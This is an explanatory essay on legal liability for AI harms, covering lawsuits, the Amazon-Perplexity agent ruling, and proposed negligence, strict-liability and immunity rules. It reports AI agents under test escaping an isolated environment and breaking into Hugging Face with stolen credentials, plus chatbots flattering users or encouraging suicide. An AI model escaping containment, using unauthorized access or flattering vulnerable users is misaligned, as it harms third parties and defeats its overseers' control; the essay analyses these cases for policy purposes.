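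The effect on the harm is less clear, because the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, in April 2018, just before the President signed the law. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, summarises a study of the Craigslist and Backpage closures by Helen Zeng, Brett Danaher and Michael Smith. The number of advertisements soon recovered, spread over more sites, many of them abroad. GAO also found that many of the people running such platforms had moved them overseas. The study compared cities that had relied heavily on Craigslist and Backpage with cities that had not, and found no effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women.

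The threat of prison and ruinous damages probably made companies react more sharply to this law than they would to an ordinary negligence rule. But a developer can leave a market more easily than DuPont or Craigslist could, by training its model to refuse a subject or by adding a filter. Refusals and filters also block lawful users, however, and anyone blocked can switch to an open-weight model without those restrictions.

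### Changes at AI companies

AI companies have changed their products since families began to sue them, but the timing is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused the changes. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, months before Adam Raine's parents sued in August, so their suit can't have been the reason. About a week after they sued, the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. The suit may well have hastened that announcement, but the bad publicity it brought might have been enough without any prospect of damages.

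Character Technologies went further, announcing in October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The decision looks like Craigslist's, because the company gave up a group of customers instead of trying to make the service safe for them. But California had enacted SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, that same month, so the lawsuit was not the only pressure on the company.

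Comparing a developer that has been sued with one that hasn't would not settle the matter either. In the device industry, companies also slowed down when a competitor was sued, and AI developers follow one another's lawsuits at least as closely.

Insurance may matter more for deployers than for the largest developers. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, has offered American insurers clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The suppliers that kept selling to implant makers wanted proof of insurance first. If developers also required this, a start-up whose insurer had adopted the exclusion would need to buy separate cover or find a developer that didn't require it.

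## If none of the three fits, what rule has been proposed instead?

Unlike the device makers and websites in those studies, OpenAI was not serving a customer when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, instead of only replying in words. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that its AI had escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated, used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability.

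The conduit, publisher and manufacturer rules all fit this incident badly. OpenAI wasn't carrying anyone's message, because it had set up the evaluation. It hadn't published anything, and the harm to Hugging Face didn't come from anyone believing a false statement. Arguably OpenAI had sold nothing either, since a model escaping from a test is hardly a commercial sale. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release from the Office of Attorney General Sunday about a group of state attorneys general, does describe the company as having "released" an experimental model, which would bring the case closer to product liability.

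### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as an open road or clean water. A nuisance claim doesn't require a message, a publication or a sale. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, but neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face.

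The complaint reads much like a negligence claim. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

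OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own, because a 2025 California statute that Ramakrishnan cites, AB 316, bars that defence to civil liability. But the statute doesn't define what makes a developer liable in the first place.

### Who "accesses" a computer?

The obvious law for a break-in is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. In an August 2026 case about shopping, the Ninth Circuit had to decide how the act applies to agents.

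Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that when a user asks Comet's optional Assistant for a lamp, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around Amazon's site. Amazon argued that Perplexity itself was therefore entering Amazon's computers without permission. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address. In March 2026, a trial judge sided with Amazon and barred Perplexity from letting its users operate the browser on Amazon.

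At the appeal hearing, Judge Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, as Stockopedia reports. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the panel instead held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and that it was the user who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents. EFF, which filed a brief in the case, agrees with the ruling because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

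The panel said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it left open what would happen if a developer had more control over its agent. The ruling only lifted a temporary order, and the lawsuit continues in the trial court, according to ZwillGen.

If an agent is a tool, its user is responsible for what it does. OpenAI was the user in July, so on this reasoning OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. But the hacking law requires intent, and the passages Johnson quotes accuse OpenAI of running a dangerous test, not of ordering a break-in. Another judge at the hearing, Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. If it doesn't, and the company didn't mean it to break in, nobody can be punished under that law. The proposals below all try to address harm from behaviour that would be a crime if a person did it, but that no person intended.

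### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the basic rule, but widen the duty of care and make carelessness easier to prove.

Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test, and its AI sales agent then cheats a customer out of her savings. She probably has no negligence claim because she lost only money, and nobody at the company meant to deceive her. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". In another of his examples, which resembles the July break-in, a faulty model repeatedly gets into someone's online database. It damages nothing, but the owner spends heavily to understand the threat and guard against it. Such access might break the hacking law if the model counted as a person, but tort law gives the owner no claim.

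He proposes that judges borrow the missing duty from criminal law and intentional torts such as fraud. A developer would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did the same. He avoids broader duties because they would cover too much conduct. A general duty not to cause emotional distress, for example, might make a developer liable for retiring a model that its users had grown attached to, as many had to GPT-4o.

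His best argument is that the developer made the agent. In 2023 New York's highest court let investors sue a bank for failing to supervise an employee who defrauded them, although their loss was purely financial, because the bank knew or should have known that he was a risk. A bank only hires its employees, but a developer's training produces its agent's dispositions. Many developers have also promised governments that they would guard against this kind of behaviour. Safety statutes in California and New York already define some dangers as conduct by a model that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a human did it.

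The borrowed definitions depend on states of mind, though. A salesman who sells a nonexistent warranty commits fraud if he knows it doesn't exist, and makes a mistake if he doesn't. A judge would have to decide which of these a model's false statement resembles, and defamation plaintiffs already struggle with the same question. Unauthorized access is easier, since a court can usually see from the records that an agent used credentials nobody had given it. Ramakrishnan's wording is also a little too narrow to cover what happened in July, because OpenAI was testing its agents and hadn't released them. But he argues that negligence covers careless use inside a company, so a court that accepted his reasoning could easily extend the duty to testing.

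The second change is a malfunction rule. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find the developer careless from that alone, without expert evidence about what went wrong. His examples include a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, and one that agrees with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him. Courts already allow a similar inference in other negligence cases, when the accident is a kind that doesn't normally happen without carelessness.

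Ramakrishnan expects that victims in such cases could usually find evidence of carelessness anyway, but finding it is expensive. Suppose a family has an even chance of winning $400,000, so its claim is worth $200,000 before costs. If experts and document searches would cost $150,000, the claim is worth only $50,000, and the company has no reason to offer much more than that to settle. If the transcript were enough to reach a jury and the case cost $30,000, the claim would be worth $170,000.

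If its allegations are right, the California suit supports him on this point. Bonta's office had subpoena powers and much more leverage than an ordinary family would have, yet the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

A malfunction rule could turn into strict liability if jurors treated every bad answer as a malfunction. For much the same reason, the Georgia judge in *Walters* refused to accept a false statement alone as proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan limits his rule to clear cases and would let the developer answer with evidence of its precautions. He also mentions a tougher version, in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Limiting the rule to clear cases works for the chatbot that encourages suicide,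 but the limit is much harder to apply to ordinary flattery, where the same reply might comfort one user and harm another.

Even with both changes, Ramakrishnan doesn't think liability is enough, partly because it discourages developers from investigating their models' risks. He wants regulators or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating those risks.

### Treating the agent like an employee

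Some scholars would extend vicarious liability to AI. Under this rule, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them with care. Western Union was responsible on this basis for its New Ulm operator's bad faith in the "Slippery Sam" case. For AI, a court would ask whether a person who had done what the AI agent did would be liable, and if so it would hold the company liable.

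The argument for vicarious liability is that without it, a shop that replaced its sales staff with an AI agent would escape liability for fraud. The rule also covers harm that doesn't involve a sale, and the victim doesn't have to find out what the company did wrong.

Ramakrishnan opposes the idea, and one difficulty he raises is which baseline to use when judging whether software was negligent. A model might read X-rays better than most doctors but occasionally miss a fracture that any student would spot. By human standards the miss is careless, so the hospital or the developer pays, even though patients overall are better off. If judges compared the model with other models instead, they would need to know which mistakes a reasonable model makes, and that changes every few months.

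It's also unclear who the employer is. In the Amazon case, a user set the task, Perplexity's servers supplied the instructions, and the agent ran on the user's computer. Treating the user as the employer could make someone who only wanted to buy a lamp liable for a hack. The employer is easier to identify in the July break-in, since OpenAI was the only candidate. But employers usually aren't liable for what employees do for their own purposes, so OpenAI could argue that attacking an outside company wasn't part of the evaluation. Hugging Face could answer that agents in a cybersecurity test were doing the kind of thing they had been set to do, but in the wrong place.

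### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite generally pays for the damage it causes, even if they were careful. American courts apply this rule only to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. They look at how serious the risk is, whether reasonable care can remove it, how common the activity is, and whether its value outweighs the danger.

Gabriel Weil disagrees with Ramakrishnan that negligence is enough, and would apply strict liability to advanced AI. He would add punitive damages, so that after a small accident a company would also pay for having risked a much larger one that it could never have afforded. This directly addresses the problem of companies that can't pay for a catastrophe, because it collects some of the money beforehand. Strict liability also spares courts from identifying the missing precaution in a system that its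 own makers don't fully understand.

The category applies to activities, though, and building a foundation model involves too many different ones to classify together. The same model helps children with homework and searches software for weaknesses. Calling all of it abnormally dangerous would raise the same problem of lost benefits that led Ramakrishnan to prefer negligence. A narrower version might cover only certain work, such as testing agents that can attack computers.

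Even then, each side in the California case has made an argument that helps the other on this question. Bonta says the attack was foreseeable and blames a flawed test environment without proper oversight. If better testing would have prevented it, the activity is dangerous only when done carelessly, and negligence is the right rule. OpenAI says every major lab has the same problem. That is a reasonable defence to a charge of carelessness, but if even the best labs can't prevent their agents from doing this, testing them starts to resemble blasting, which carries strict liability.

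The table shows how each rule might work if Hugging Face itself sued over the break-in.

| Rule | What Hugging Face would have to show | OpenAI's likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence as it stands | A duty that covers its kind of loss, and a precaution OpenAI should have taken | Money spent on investigating a break-in isn't recoverable |
| Negligence with Ramakrishnan's changes | The agents clearly malfunctioned, in a way that would be a crime for a person | It had taken reasonable care |
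| Vicarious liability | A person who did the same would be liable, and it was part of the assigned work | The attack was outside the task |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Testing such agents belongs in the category, and the danger that puts it there caused the loss | Careful testing is safe |

OpenAI's last answer would be an awkward one to give, because it invites the question of why this test wasn't safe.

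### Different rules for different parts of the business

A court doesn't have to choose one rule for a whole company such as Google, which rents out processors, runs a chatbot and publishes summaries of web pages. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose work Ramakrishnan cites, argue for product liability, strict liability or no liability for some harms and negligence for others. The telegraph cases similarly separated a company's duty to serve from its liability for errors.

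This approach has the advantage of following what the company controls, but companies can redesign their products to fall into the mildest category. Perplexity won partly because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* (Miller, 2026) suggests that developers have a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices. Such agents aren't obviously safer, and they buy the shopper the same product.

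Commenting on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at what a developer does to help its users, and to treat the developer as the actor once it crosses a line nobody has yet defined. He thinks this approach could reconcile the Ninth Circuit's ruling with earlier ones, but would lead to inconsistent results and expensive defences. He also asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users, since the court noted that Amazon can still regulate them through its terms of service.

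### Dividing the duty between developer and deployer

Responsibility can also be split among the companies that supply a service. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), starts with the developer but can make a deployer liable as if it were the developer. This happens if the deployer materially and substantially changes the product, or if it intentionally misuses the product against the express warranty and that misuse causes the harm. A bank that retrained its chatbot to push risky loans could therefore be liable for the results.

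Ramakrishnan would keep ordinary negligence for the developer but limit the liability of some others. A company that just supplies computing power might be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, and non-profit safety testers might need complete immunity. Immunity seems sensible, since a tester who fears being sued over a model's flaws has a good reason not to examine it.

Splitting duties among companies works badly when each can blame another. Ramakrishnan describes a small business whose customer-service agent malfunctions and makes an offer that a customer accepts and relies on. He thinks neither contract law nor the law of agency clearly binds the business to the offer, and the developer currently owes the customer nothing. He would consider letting her sue the developer if it had been careless. That would give her a remedy, but she dealt only with the business and may not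 know who trained the model. Making the business pay first and then recover the money from the developer would be easier for her, though small businesses would need contracts that let them do so.

### Immunity earned by safety practice

The remaining proposal resembles Western Union's message form. It would protect developers from claims if they met certain conditions, but those conditions concern safety and disclosure rather than equal service.

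On June 12, 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a federal version, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification. The card describes the training data, tests, limits and safeguards. The specification includes the system prompt, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to human raters. The developer could black out trade secrets unrelated to safety, but only with a written justification. It would also have to tell professionals about known weaknesses.

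The protection doesn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It also fails if the developer doesn't update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and that omission causes the harm.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, argues that professionals already have a duty to check the tools they use, and can do so properly only if developers reveal how the tools work. This resembles the argument for repeated telegrams, in which the person who knows what is at stake decides how much checking to do. But Frank Primrose was choosing for himself, whereas a patient injured because her doctor relied on a model that got a dose wrong made no such choice. She could sue the doctor, but if the doctor had acted reasonably she would probably recover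 nothing from anyone.

The bill's definition of "error" makes this worse because it covers false or incomplete output "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". The immunity therefore applies where a negligence claim would be strongest, unless the developer was reckless. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, and like the AI LEAD Act it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 2027.

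Illinois considered a bill to shield some AI developers from liability for disasters. Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train or cost over $100 million in computing. Their developers would not be liable for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

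A developer qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. Alternatively, a developer with such a protocol could agree to be bound by certain EU safety requirements, or sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to test its models, though this route did not require the model to pass the tests.

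The bill covered the type of behaviour seen in July, but the damage would have had to reach $1 billion. Under the bill, a careless developer could owe damages to every family if its model killed 99 people, but nothing if it killed 100. This might be defensible if no developer could pay for a disaster that size, but the largest now could.

SB 3444's conditions for immunity were also weak. In the earlier example, a developer that could earn immunity with $1 million of paperwork would skip the filters and alignment training, and the expected harm would stay at $100 million, as it would with no liability at all. If immunity required proof of both safeguards, the developer would spend $30 million and the expected harm would fall to $20 million, the same result as under negligence. SB 3444 was closer to the paperwork version, because each developer wrote its own protocol and the bill set no minimum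 standard for the safeguards in it. The exclusion for recklessness would have helped victims somewhat, but they would have had to prove recklessness. They might have tried to do so by showing that a developer knew its models were dangerous, as has been alleged of OpenAI.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", which overstates the protection, since the bill did not shield reckless developers or cover smaller harms. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for its other provisions. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), which reprints the newsletter Transformer's account, quotes policy lawyer Charlie Bullock calling it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all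 time". The bill missed its Senate deadline and went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to write and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. It also requires annual independent audits (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

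An audit would be a better condition for immunity than a document the developer writes about itself, because someone else checks whether the company keeps its promises. But Illinois required audits without offering immunity in return, and two of the companies that would have to undergo them supported the requirement. Michigan did much the same in 1893, when it kept telegraph companies' duty to the public and removed their limits on liability.
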